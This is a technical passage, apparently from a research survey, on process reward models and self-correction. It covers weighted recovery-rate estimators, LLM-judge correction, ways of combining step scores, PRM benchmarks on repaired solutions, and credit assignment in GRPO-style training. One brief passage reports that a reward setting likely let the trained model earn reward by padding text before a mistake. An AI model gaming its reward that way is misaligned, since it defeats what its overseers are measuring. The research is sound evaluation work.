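The weighted recovery rate is 150 ÷ 6,900, or 2.2% per step, and the weighted relapse rate is 40 ÷ 600, or 6.7%. Without weights, they would be 5.4% and 8.9%. Estimating recovery from final answers required assuming that a recovered solution is no more likely to go wrong than one that never erred. A developer can now test that assumption by comparing the relapse rate with the hazard of a first error.

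The 2.2% averages short solutions, which recover at 10% per step, with long ones, which recover at 0.5%. A developer should estimate such groups separately and let the rates change with time since the error. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025), which models repeated attempts at a problem, assumes a constant chance of improvement from one attempt to the next. But in *TurnBench-MS* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning games played over several rounds, models' conclusions were wrong about 65–70% of the time in the first round after an error and nearly 100% of the time by the fifth consecutive round of errors. Some of the rise may come from hard games, which are overrepresented among those still going wrong after several rounds.

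If r(k) and g(k) are the weighted recovery and relapse rates k steps after the first error, the chance s(k) that the reasoning is sound at that point follows

s(k + 1) = (1 − g(k)) × s(k) + r(k) × (1 − s(k)), with s(0) = 0.

This is the earlier recurrence with rates that can differ at every step. The general version, for any number of states, is the Aalen–Johansen estimator. Holmes and colleagues used it on their weighted data to separate deaths among patients in care from deaths among those who had left care. For written solutions, it helps to add two states, "finished sound" and "finished in error". Otherwise the later rates describe only unfinished solutions, which may be the ones with problems.

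A labeller doesn't have to follow a long solution to the end. The software could decide at random whether labelling continues, once at the first error and again ten steps later, with a probability of 0.5 each time. This would give more labels just after the error and fewer later on. The first ten steps after the error would have a weight of 2, and the rest a weight of 4, because the two probabilities multiply to 0.25. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* builds weights for clinical trials the same way, visit by visit.

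### Adding a model's judgments

A language model judge can read all 600 solutions cheaply, but its labels contain mistakes. People's labels on the random sample show how often it is wrong and in which direction, so the developer can correct its total. If m_i is 1 when the judge reports a recovery in solution i and 0 when it doesn't, the corrected estimate is

(1/N) × Σ [m_i + (R_i / π_i) × (Y_i − m_i)].

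Suppose the judge reports recoveries in 168 of the 600 solutions, or 28%. In the 150 short solutions that people also read, it misses 6 recoveries and reports 9 that didn't happen. In the 30 long ones, it misses none and wrongly reports one. The correction is 2 × (6 − 9) + 10 × (0 − 1) = −16, which leaves 152 recoveries, or 25.3%. The standard error is 2.4 points, compared with 3.4 from human labels alone. Reaching 2.4 with human labels alone would take nearly twice as many followed solutions.

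Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust. As Bang and Robins (2005) explain in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models*, it is accurate in large samples if either the follow-up probabilities or the predictions are right. In their simulations, where the true mean was 1, the average error was at most 0.02 when at least one of the two was right and 0.32 when both were wrong. A developer who sets the follow-up probabilities knows they are right, so a judge that predicts poorly can make the estimate less precise but cannot bias it.

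*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used the same formula to measure how well a judge picks the best of several responses. The estimate was 21.0% with reference labels for every prompt and 23.2% with labels for a random tenth of them. The 95% interval widened from 4.4 to 11.8 points.

In machine learning, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced nearly the same estimator in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. When all solutions have the same follow-up probability, the estimate is the judge's average minus the judge's average error on the human sample, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that multiplies every judge label by a number λ. Setting λ = 1 leaves the judge labels unchanged, and with λ = 0 the estimate uses only human labels. The estimate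 is unbiased for any fixed λ, and a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone.

The choice of λ matters when recoveries are rare. Suppose that on the 30 long solutions the judge instead misses one recovery and wrongly reports three. It still agrees with people on 26 of 30, though a judge that never reported a recovery would agree on 27. At λ = 1 the standard error rises to 3.6 points, worse than with no judge. Setting λ to about 0.36 for long solutions lowers it to 3.0.

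Correlation is therefore a better guide than agreement. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between judge and human labels, which makes a human sample about as informative as one 1.5 times as large. On the long solutions, the squared correlation is only 0.2 for the judge with four mistakes and 0.72 for the judge with one.

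The judge must not have trained on the same human labels, or its errors on them will look too small. A developer may want to follow solutions more often when the judge seems unsure. That works if the software saves each solution's probability of being followed, but changing these probabilities in response to labels already collected is harder to analyse. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of this work assumes sampling doesn't depend on earlier results, though some newer methods allow it to.

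### Training a PRM on the continued labels

The same weights can go into a PRM's training loss. If ℓ_it is the cross-entropy penalty on step t of solution i, and z_i is the position of its first error, the total loss is

Σ_i [ Σ_(t ≤ z_i) ℓ_it + (R_i / π_i) × Σ_(t > z_i) ℓ_it ].

Steps up to the first error have a weight of 1 because people label all of them. For an error-free solution, the first sum covers every step. In the 600-solution example, the followed solutions supply 750 later labels with a weight of 2 and 600 with a weight of 10. Their weighted total is 7,500, the number of steps after a first error in all 600 solutions. *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed* (Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao, 1994) gives the theory for fitting models with such weights, including when researchers leave data out by design.

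Weights matter less for training a PRM than for estimating a rate. Whether a step is right depends mainly on text in the PRM's input, so a perfectly flexible PRM would learn the same scores with or without weights. A real PRM has limited capacity and data, and the weights make its errors on long solutions count in proportion to how common those solutions are. They also make training noisier, because a few labels have ten times the usual influence. Trying both weighted and unweighted training would be reasonable.

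A developer could also put the judge's labels into the loss. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a general doubly robust loss for language models. For cross-entropy, it amounts to replacing each label after the first error with

judge's label + (R_i / π_i) × (human label − judge's label).

If a person marks a step right in a followed long solution and the judge marks it wrong, the training target becomes 10. If they disagree the other way, it becomes −9. These targets average out over many similar steps, but a large network can memorise single steps. When a step's target is outside the range from 0 to 1, the network can lower the loss without limit by making its score more extreme. The plain weighted loss doesn't have this problem, so I would use it for training and keep the judge-corrected estimator for measuring recovery.

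No published PRM appears to use randomly continued labels with any of these estimators. The closest work is *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, whose PRM predicts the probability that each step breaks sound reasoning and the probability that it repairs faulty reasoning. These are versions of h and r that depend on the text. The researchers trained the model on a fifth of PRM800K and on solutions with outcome labels only. When they fixed the repair probability at zero, accuracy in beam search fell from 72.2% to 68.9%, and accuracy after reinforcement learning fell from 65.4% to 63.2%.

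This suggests that repair is worth modelling. But PRM800K contains no observed repairs, so the model had to learn about them mostly from final answers. To check its repair scores, the researchers had to ask a language model to label about 10,000 pairs of steps. Continued human labels would provide direct evidence for both training and checking.

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reduces the work of step labelling by concentrating on selected solutions, but it still stops labelling each solution at the first error.

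### What these estimators cannot fix

If the software never continues some kind of solution, weighting can't correct for the gap. Suppose the developer excludes 60 of the 600 flawed solutions because they are too long, and the weighted recovery rate among the other 540 is 27%. The overall rate could then be anywhere from 24%, if none of the 60 recover, to 34%, if all of them do. A judge could guess the outcomes for those 60, but nobody would have checked its accuracy on such solutions.

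Labellers who give up cause a similar problem. The tracers in Zambia could not establish what had happened to a quarter of the patients they looked for. Robins and colleagues handle such cases by multiplying the probability of selection by the probability of successful follow-up. If labellers finish two-thirds of the long solutions they start, the probability falls from 0.1 to 0.067 and the weight rises from 10 to 15. This works only if, among solutions with similar recorded features, the ones labellers abandon recover as often as the ones they finish. That assumption may well fail for confusing solutions, so paying for a second labeller is better than relying on the adjustment.

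Weights also can't recover solutions that no labeller saw, such as the solutions with right answers that OpenAI mostly filtered out of phase 2 of PRM800K. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reweights human ratings from one population to match another, which can help when some kinds of solution are too rare in the sample but not when they are missing altogether.

All these methods assume the human labels are correct. If labellers overlook a fifth of recoveries because the model replaced a wrong number without saying so, a true rate of 31% will look like 25%, and reading more solutions won't fix this. A judge that misses the same recoveries will agree with the labellers, which makes the estimate look more reliable than it is. The remedy is to have an expert reread a random part of the followed sample, looking specifically for silent repairs.

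The estimate applies only to the model that wrote the solutions, so the developer has to repeat it with new solutions after further training. With two samples like the one in the example, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of 4.8 points, so only a change of more than about 9 points would be clearly distinguishable from sampling error. Lowering that threshold to 5 points would take about 640 followed solutions in each round.

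## Scoring and testing on solutions that contain a corrected error

A PRM scores each step, but choosing among finished solutions requires one score per solution. The rule for combining step scores can reject a solution that contains a corrected error, even when the PRM has scored every step correctly.

### Ways to combine step scores

Suppose a PRM gives the eight steps of the 17 × 24 + 13 solution scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.10, 0.15, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95. These scores are good because the slip and the step that builds on it score low, while the correction and every step after it score high. Another eight-step solution reaches a wrong answer, and the PRM gives each of its steps 0.80, which indicates mild doubt.

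| Rule | Recovered solution (right answer) | Rival (wrong answer) | Answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.010 | 0.168 | wrong |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.80 | wrong |
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.80 | wrong |
| Geometric mean | 0.57 | 0.80 | wrong |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.80 | right |

The recovered solution's low product of step scores accurately estimates the chance that it contains no error, but that is the wrong quantity for someone who only wants the right answer. The two low scores alone multiply to 0.015, and a rival solution scoring 0.80 at every step would need 21 steps before its product fell below the recovered solution's. The product suits proofs in which every line must be correct, and it is still common. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the product for PRMs trained as right-or-wrong classifiers and the minimum for PRMs that produce other kinds of score.

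The product also favours solutions that leave out steps, because each missing step removes a factor below 1. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured this with seven PRMs and pools of 32 solutions per problem. Zheng deleted a step from one solution, replaced another candidate in the pool with the shortened copy, and checked whether the choice changed. On average, it changed 9.6 percentage points more often under the product than under the geometric mean.

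Scoring rules that differ in this way can still have similar accuracy. With a Qwen PRM and the original pools, the product and the geometric mean chose different solutions for 216 of 500 MATH problems, but the product got 372 answers right and the geometric mean got 369.

Scoring a solution by its minimum step score rates it no higher than its worst step. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compares the minimum with the product, the mean and the maximum. The mean performed slightly better, but the researchers kept the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. That is a good reason for finished proofs, but a weaker one for reasoning in which the model has withdrawn the error.

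The mean penalizes a corrected error less, but extra text can change it. If the model restated its answer in four more steps at 0.95 each, the recovered solution's mean would rise to 0.81 and exceed the rival's. A wrong solution's mean could rise in the same way.

Last-step scoring works when the final score already takes the whole solution into account. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that last-step scoring beat taking the product or minimum of the step scores for PRMs trained on rollout labels. Such a PRM estimates the chance of success, so its latest estimate replaces the earlier ones. The product and the minimum did better than last-step scoring for PRMs trained on labels from people or a language model judge. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) similarly reports that last-step scoring did poorly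 for PRMs trained on PRM800K and much better for those trained on data like Math-Shepherd.

These comparisons used ordinary samples of solutions, in which recoveries were probably rare, so they don't show which rule works best for a model that often corrects itself.

A developer who knows which steps the model has withdrawn can leave them out and still use the product of the remaining scores. Without steps 3 and 4, the recovered solution scores 0.70, well above the rival. This is a simple version of judging only the reasoning the model still stands by, and identifying the withdrawn steps is just as difficult.

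Another option is to judge the outcome first and use step scores only to choose among the solutions that pass. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AgentProcessBench* on tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with eight attempts per task. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the judge, taking the first attempt it predicted would succeed gave 56.6% accuracy, taking the attempt with the highest share of good steps gave 54.7%, and combining the two gave 64.2%. The gain was smaller with Gemini 3 Flash, and one of the five judges did better with the share of good steps alone. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 53 tasks, so the 7.6-point gain over predicted success alone would be four tasks.

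### How last-step scoring can fail

Last-step scoring picks the recovered solution only if the PRM's scores rise again after the correction. A PRM trained on later-steps-negative labels learns to keep scores low after an error, as does the conditional reward model described earlier. Zhang, Shan and colleagues present this as a strength of the conditional model. If such a PRM gave the worked example 0.10 at every step from step 3 onward, last-step scoring would choose the rival too.

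The opposite problem arises when a PRM judges each step only by whether it follows from the one before. In the solution with the uncorrected slip, the last step correctly adds 398 and 13 to get 411. Such a PRM could score that step at 0.95, the same as the last step of the recovered solution.

Many PRMs also accept wrong steps that look right. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) calls this overcredit bias and traces it partly to training data in which right steps outnumber wrong ones, even within failed solutions. A confident but mistaken correction, such as "Wait, 17 × 4 is 48, not 58", might benefit from this bias. Multiplying the step scores still lowers the solution's score because the PRM scored the original error low, whereas last-step scoring applies no penalty if the PRM wrongly accepts the final step.

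Some PRMs rely heavily on the last step whichever rule the developer chooses. Four of the open PRMs that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues examined, including MathShepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B, each gave the lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. In those cases the minimum and the last-step score are the same, and the PRM acts much like a model that scores only outcomes.

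### A direct test on recovered solutions

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues tested whether existing PRMs misclassify solutions in which a model corrects itself. They built two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other each solution contained wrong steps that the model later corrected. Three open PRMs then classified each solution as correct or incorrect.

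| PRM | Accuracy on error-free solutions | Accuracy on recovered solutions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% | 10 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% | 34 |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% | 52 |

All three did worse on recovered solutions, and two did much worse. Whatever the cause, a developer who used MathShepherd-PRM-7B to filter solutions would discard almost three-quarters of the recovered ones, all of which have the right answer.

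The cause is harder to establish, partly because "correct" is ambiguous for a recovered solution. If a solution passes only when every step passes, a perfect judge of steps would score 0% on the second set, because every solution there contains a wrong step. If only the last step counts, the same judge would score 100%. Whether a low score indicates good error-finding or a fault therefore depends on the scoring rule.

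Neither set contains a wrong answer, so a PRM that approved everything would score 100% on both. The 88% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B could mean that it recognises corrections, or that it did not detect the errors.

The two sets may also differ in difficulty. Models make and correct more mistakes on hard problems, and PRMs are less reliable on those problems even when a solution has no mistakes. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues report the share of error-free solutions that each PRM accepted in each part of ProcessBench. The table compares the results for grade-school problems from GSM8K with those for competition problems from OlympiadBench.

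| PRM | Error-free GSM8K solutions cleared | Error-free OlympiadBench solutions cleared | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 96% | 86% | 11 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 83% | 32% | 51 |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 92% | 71% | 21 |

Difficulty alone could therefore produce drops as large as those Yang and colleagues found for the Qwen and Skywork PRMs, but it would not easily explain the 52-point drop for MathShepherd-PRM-7B. This probably overestimates the effect of difficulty, since the two sets differ less in difficulty than grade-school and olympiad problems do.

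Length is another possible cause. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) gave models a wrong first step to continue from, and they wrote more than when they started from the question alone. When step scores are multiplied together, a longer solution scores lower even if the PRM scores every step highly. At 0.97 per step, a solution of 7 steps scores 0.81 and one of 26 steps scores 0.45, so a cutoff of 0.5 would pass the first and reject the second. These step counts are roughly the averages that Yang and colleagues report for GSM8K and AIME 2024.

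These solutions may also differ in style from a PRM's training data. Yang and colleagues show that their solutions have more steps, and more text in each step, than those in the open datasets used to train PRMs. A PRM might give a low score to a long passage beginning with "Wait" because its training data contained few like it.

MathShepherd-PRM-7B rejected 73% of the recovered solutions, but the corrected mistakes may not be the reason. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that, on average, it located the error in only 14% of the ProcessBench solutions that contain an error but end with the right answer, so it may often miss corrected mistakes too.

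### Precision and recall on single steps

Yang and colleagues also tested how well PRMs judge individual steps. They used their own generator to produce 800 solutions to problems from MATH500 and AIME 2024, and labelled the steps using o1 and human reviewers. In the table, precision is the share of steps the PRM passed that were correct, and recall is the share of correct steps that it passed.

| PRM | Precision | Recall |
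|---|---|---|
| Trained by Yang and colleagues on PRM800K | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Trained by Yang and colleagues on Math-Shepherd | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Trained by Yang and colleagues on full labels | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The PRM trained on PRM800K passed nearly every correct step, but over a third of the steps it passed were wrong. The figures in the second row imply that at most about 62% of all the steps were correct. If the share was close to that, a PRM that passed every step would have had a precision of about 0.62 and a recall of 1, almost the same as the figures in the first three rows.

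The PRM800K model accepted too many wrong steps, whereas it should have rejected too many right ones if first-error labels simply made PRMs harsh on corrections. Labels are an even weaker explanation for the two PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd data, because one passed almost everything and the other rejected most of the right steps. Rollout labels give credit to repaired mistakes, which might explain the lenient model but not the strict one. The two models must differ in some other way, such as the base model, the training settings or where a fixed cutoff falls among their scores.

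The result for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B suggests the same. When its developers prepared their rollout data, they removed every step after the first one labelled wrong, so that later steps would not confuse the PRM. The model still had the smallest drop on recovered solutions.

Its leniency is a likely reason. It passed 97% of correct steps but also many wrong ones, and it accepted more recovered solutions than any other PRM. The two strict PRMs accepted far fewer. The direct test may therefore have at least partly measured how readily each PRM accepts anything.

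The PRM trained on full labels has the best balance, but it had an advantage because the test solutions came from the same generator as its training data. These figures also pool all steps, so a PRM could misclassify every correction and still score well if corrections were a small share of the steps.

### What benchmarks record after the first error

ProcessBench can't show whether a PRM is bad at judging corrections, though *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes it as the most direct way to evaluate a PRM. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,400 solutions for the benchmark and had experts label each one only with the position of its first wrong step, or −1 if there is none.

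Suppose one PRM gives the worked example the scores at the start of this section, and another gives 0.10 to every step from step 3 onward. Both put the first error at step 3, so both get full marks. With last-step scoring, only the first would choose the right answer over the rival's wrong one.

ProcessBench could still be a useful source of recoveries. Of its 1,700 solutions with right answers, 521 contain an error. The share rises from 3.5% on GSM8K to 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest part. Some of these solutions must have reached the answer by luck, and others may have recovered. The file keeps the steps after the first error, so a developer could have people label them. There may be few recoveries, because the solutions come from Qwen and Llama models that were not trained to write long, self-correcting reasoning.

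*Hard2Verify* labels each of 1,860 steps in proofs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake or derives from one, and a proof counts as wrong if any step does. A proof that corrected its own error would therefore count as wrong. There may be few such proofs, because the prompt asked for exam-style proofs and a model would normally backtrack before writing one.

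The benchmark is more useful for measuring leniency. The results imply that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B passed about 87% of correct steps and caught only 28% of wrong ones, which fits its high recall and low precision in the test by Yang and colleagues.

DeltaBench, from *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, comes closer to what is needed because it requires a PRM to find every section that contains an error, not only the first. About 67.8% of the reflections in its solutions were useless. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B found 30% of the faulty sections, and 35% of the sections it flagged were faulty.

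But according to *When the Chain Breaks*, DeltaBench leaves out errors that the model may have corrected later. A PRM that flags the error in step 3 could then be marked wrong for a false positive, while ProcessBench would give it full credit. DeltaBench's main score also doesn't treat corrections separately, although its reflection labels would allow it.

*AgentProcessBench* gives the clearest rule for scoring logs of AI agents, and has human labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs. Each step gets +1 if it is right and makes progress, 0 if it is neutral, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After an error, every step that depends on it gets −1 until the agent explicitly corrects the error or moves on to an unrelated subtask. A step that identifies an earlier error and takes suitable action to correct it gets +1.

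Fan and colleagues report both the share of all steps that a judge labels correctly and the share of runs in which it finds the first error. The two measures can rank judges differently. Without extended thinking, Gemini 3 Flash labelled 78.3% of steps correctly and found the first error in 55.0% of runs, while GPT-5.2-Chat labelled 74.8% of steps correctly and found the first error in 61.1% of runs. Neither measure isolates corrective steps. A developer could find them in the published labels by looking for a +1 after a −1, but would have to read those steps because some will start another subtask instead of correcting the error.

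Fan and colleagues also tried judging each step without carrying errors forward. With this change, the two-stage selection described earlier got seven fewer GAIA tasks right with DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as judge and three fewer with Gemini 3 Flash, but two more with the weaker DeepSeek-V3.2. With so few tasks, these differences are only slight evidence that keeping track of uncorrected errors helps a capable judge.

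Other benchmarks test whether a model can recover from an error, which is a different skill from judging a recovery. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) gives agents plans and tool results that contain natural or injected errors, then grades their diagnosis and their new plan. GPT-5.2 scored 81.8 out of 100 for diagnosis on the easier level but 41.2 for replanning. A test of PRMs could usefully borrow the criterion that checks whether the agent repaired both the fault and the earlier or later work connected with it.

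### Building matched solutions

A better test would use solutions to the same problem that share an error and differ only in what follows it. Kang and colleagues found that most reflections confirm an answer instead of correcting it, so natural examples are scarce, but a program can generate such solutions.

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) builds half of such a test. It starts from a chain of logical deductions that a symbolic prover has verified, inserts an error at a chosen step, and recomputes every later step from the faulty result. For most error types, the prover confirms that the faulty step doesn't follow from the steps before it. A language model then puts the correct and faulty chains into words, using the same names and background for both. In a trial on 100 chains, Gemini 3.1 judged 94.1% of steps correctly and located the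 first error in 82.5% of chains. For GPT-5, the figures were 86.6% and 57.5%.

These faulty chains all carry their error forward, so the test also needs versions that correct the error and versions that only appear to correct it. The first four versions in the table share steps 1 to 4 of the worked example, including the error. The last version has the correct values, 68 and 408, in steps 3 and 4.

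| Version | Step 5 | Step 6 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, not 58 | So 17 × 24 is 408 | 421 |
| Carried forward | The two products were 340 and 58 | So 17 × 24 is 398 | 411 |
| False repair, wrong value | Wait, 17 × 4 is 48, not 58 | So 17 × 24 is 388 | 401 |
| False repair, value not used | Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, not 58 | So 17 × 24 is 398 | 411 |
| No error | Wait, is 17 × 4 really 68? Yes | So 17 × 24 is 408 | 421 |

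All five versions use the same problem and have eight steps, so neither difficulty nor length can explain differences in their scores. The error-free version includes a "Wait" to show whether a PRM penalizes the word itself. The two false repairs test for different weaknesses. A PRM that rewards the language of correction will accept the wrong value, and a PRM that checks each statement alone may miss that the model found 68 and then did not use it.

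The program should vary the type of error, its position, and the number of steps before the repair. In some solutions, the model should repair the error without comment, writing only 340 + 68 = 408. A language model can reword the solutions so they don't all sound alike, but the program must then recheck the numbers.

Constructed errors may still be easier or harder to judge than real ones. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* suggests a way to collect more natural examples. Its researchers inserted a wrong first step into a model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. For most models, accuracy fell by only 3.7 to 11.4 points, so many continuations must have overcome the wrong step. A developer could sample several continuations from each wrong step and have people sort them into real repairs, false repairs and errors carried forward. The developer would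 need to run the model directly, since commercial services generally don't let users write inside the model's reasoning.

### Scoring the test

The developer should first choose a cutoff on separate solutions, then keep it fixed for every version. Three rates are worth reporting.

- **Error detection** is the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM scores the injected error below the cutoff.
- **Repair recognition** is the share of repaired solutions in which it scores the repair and every later step above the cutoff.
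- **False-repair rejection** is the share of falsely repaired solutions in which it scores both the step where the repair fails and the last step below the cutoff. The repair fails at step 5 if the new value is wrong and at step 6 if the model doesn't use it.

A PRM that passes everything gets 100% for repair recognition and 0% for false-repair rejection, and one that rejects everything gets the reverse. Reporting only one of these rates would repeat the problem with the two-set test. It also helps to calculate repair recognition separately for solutions in which the PRM detected the error, because a PRM that missed the error can hardly have recognised its repair.

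A PRM trained to predict whether the whole solution so far is free of errors can be expected to fail on repair recognition, because its training labels mark a solution as wrong even after the error is corrected. The developer can still learn from this result not to use that PRM's last-step score to pick answers.

The same solutions can test the combining rules. The repaired and carried-forward versions share their first four steps, so if the slip has the lowest score, the minimum is the same for both and can't separate them. Each repaired solution should therefore also be compared with an unrelated wrong solution to the same problem, like the rival with 0.80 at every step.

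### How many problems the test needs

Comparing versions of the same problem makes the test efficient, but only problems on which the PRM's verdicts differ affect the result. One of Zheng's comparisons in *StrictPRMBench* covered 397 problems, but the choice changed under one rule and not the other on only five. It changed under the same rule all five times, but the exact test for paired results still gave p = 0.0625. Getting below 0.05 requires at least six such problems, even if they all change under the same rule.

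Let δ be the difference we want to detect between two acceptance rates, and d the share of problems on which the two verdicts differ. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the approximate number of problems is

n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²))² / δ².

Suppose a PRM accepts 98% of error-free solutions and 88% of repaired ones, as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did. Suppose also that it accepts only the error-free version for 12% of problems and only the repaired version for 2%. Then δ is 0.10 and d is 0.14, and the formula gives 108 problems. The exact test needs slightly more, so 125 would be safe.

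Detecting smaller differences takes many more problems. A developer would need 469 problems to distinguish two PRMs whose repair recognition rates differ by 5 points, if the PRMs disagree on 15% of problems. Estimating a single rate of about 80% to within 5 points takes 246.

A test with 500 problems would cover all of these. With five versions of each, the PRM would have to score 2,500 solutions, which takes little compute. The labels come from how the program built the solutions, so people would need to check only a sample, perhaps 100, to make sure the rewording hasn't changed which steps are right.

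The 500 problems must all be different, because ten errors inserted into one problem add much less information than ten errors in separate problems. To compare groups, such as announced and silent repairs, a developer should build both kinds for every problem, so that each comparison can use all 500.

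## Checking whether reinforcement learning discourages self-correction

When a PRM undervalues corrections, a developer who uses it to choose among finished solutions misses some correct ones. Using it for reinforcement learning could do more lasting damage, because the model being trained learns to write whatever earns reward. If corrections lower its reward, the model may stop making them.

Whether self-correction lowers the reward depends on how the training method divides credit within a solution and on who judges whether the final answer is right.

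### How GRPO divides credit

Many methods for training reasoning models build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several rollouts for each question, and an automatic checker gives each one a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then compares each rollout with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

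Every token in the rollout gets this advantage. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a group has two right rollouts and two wrong ones. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every token in the right rollouts gets +1 and every token in the wrong ones gets −1. A solution that recovers from a mistake counts as right, so the mistake, the correction and the answer all get +1. In a wrong rollout, the correct opening steps get −1, the same as the mistake that follows them. If all four rollouts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

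### Sparing the steps before the first error

Two recent methods find the first error in each failed rollout and treat the tokens before it more favourably. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu and colleagues call theirs Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO). It uses a PRM only to locate errors, and only in rollouts with a wrong final answer. The model numbers its steps, and the first step that the PRM scores below 0.8 counts as the first error. Each token then gets a value:

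- 1 in a right rollout
- α in the rewarded part of a wrong rollout, which lies before the first error
- 0 everywhere else.

The advantage is this value minus the group average, not divided by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues set α to 0.5. For more capable models, they also recommend setting any negative advantage in the rewarded part to zero.

They had evidence that these openings are worth keeping. On 8 of 30 questions from AIME 2025, a model failed in all 32 attempts but reached the right answer when it restarted from the sound opening of one of them. Some of that success may come from extra tries, since the model got 32 new continuations from each failed attempt.

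Rewarding everything before the first error also taught the model to split its work into many tiny steps, which put more text ahead of the first faulty one. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by not rewarding the last part of the text before the error. The unrewarded part had as many tokens as the question.

The table shows average percentage accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. "Mixed" is an earlier method that adds the average PRM score to the reward for a correct answer. "RTS" gives a failed rollout more reward the later its first error occurs, but spreads that reward over all its tokens.

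| Model | GRPO | Mixed | RTS | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, non-thinking mode | 42.9 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

Cliff, the method that Han and colleagues motivate by analogy with vacuous implication, replaces the PRM with a language model as teacher. The teacher first solves the problem itself. If the automatic checker accepts its solution, the teacher uses it as a reference to judge each rollout and find the first mistake in the wrong ones. If not, the group gets ordinary GRPO. Writing A_right and A_wrong for the two GRPO advantages, Cliff assigns

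- A_right − b to every token of a right rollout
- λ × A_right − b to tokens before the first mistake in a wrong rollout
- A_wrong − b to the remaining tokens of a wrong rollout.

The offset b makes the advantages average zero over all tokens in the group. Han and colleagues use λ = 0, so tokens before the mistake get only −b. With λ = 1, average math accuracy fell from 65.7% to 64.0% and responses grew from 1,506 tokens to 1,959, probably because the model could earn reward by padding the part of a failing solution that comes before the mistake.

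They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Phi-4-mini, with three teachers. As a control, they had the same teachers judge whole rollouts without locating the mistake. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on four mathematics and three programming benchmarks.

| Model trained | Teacher | Maths: control | Maths: Cliff | Code: control | Code: Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Unnamed frontier model | 62.4 | 65.7 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
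| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-32B | 61.2 | 64.6 | 25.5 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Gemma3-27B | 62.0 | 63.7 | 24.8 | 25.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Unnamed frontier model | 49.9 | 51.7 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | Qwen3-32B | 50.2 | 51.5 | 22.7 | 23.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Gemma3-27B | 49.9 | 50.9 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

GRPO without a teacher scored 61.7% on mathematics with the Qwen model and 49.8% with Phi-4-mini, so the teacher's verdicts alone made little difference. Locating the mistake added 1.0 to 3.4 points.

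Any one of these gains could be luck. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) repeated the same GRPO training 20 times with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle, and the share of puzzles the model solved ranged from 34% to 49% across runs. But Cliff beat its control in all six mathematics comparisons and VPPO beat GRPO with all three models, so the methods probably help accuracy, which is separate from their effect on self-correction.

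### What happens to a repair

Suppose each of the four rollouts is 10 tokens long, and each wrong one has 4 tokens before its first error. Before the offset, Cliff gives +1 to the 20 tokens in the correct rollouts, 0 to the 8 tokens before an error, and −1 to the other 12. These add up to 8, so b = 8 ÷ 40 = 0.2.

| Tokens | GRPO | Cliff, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
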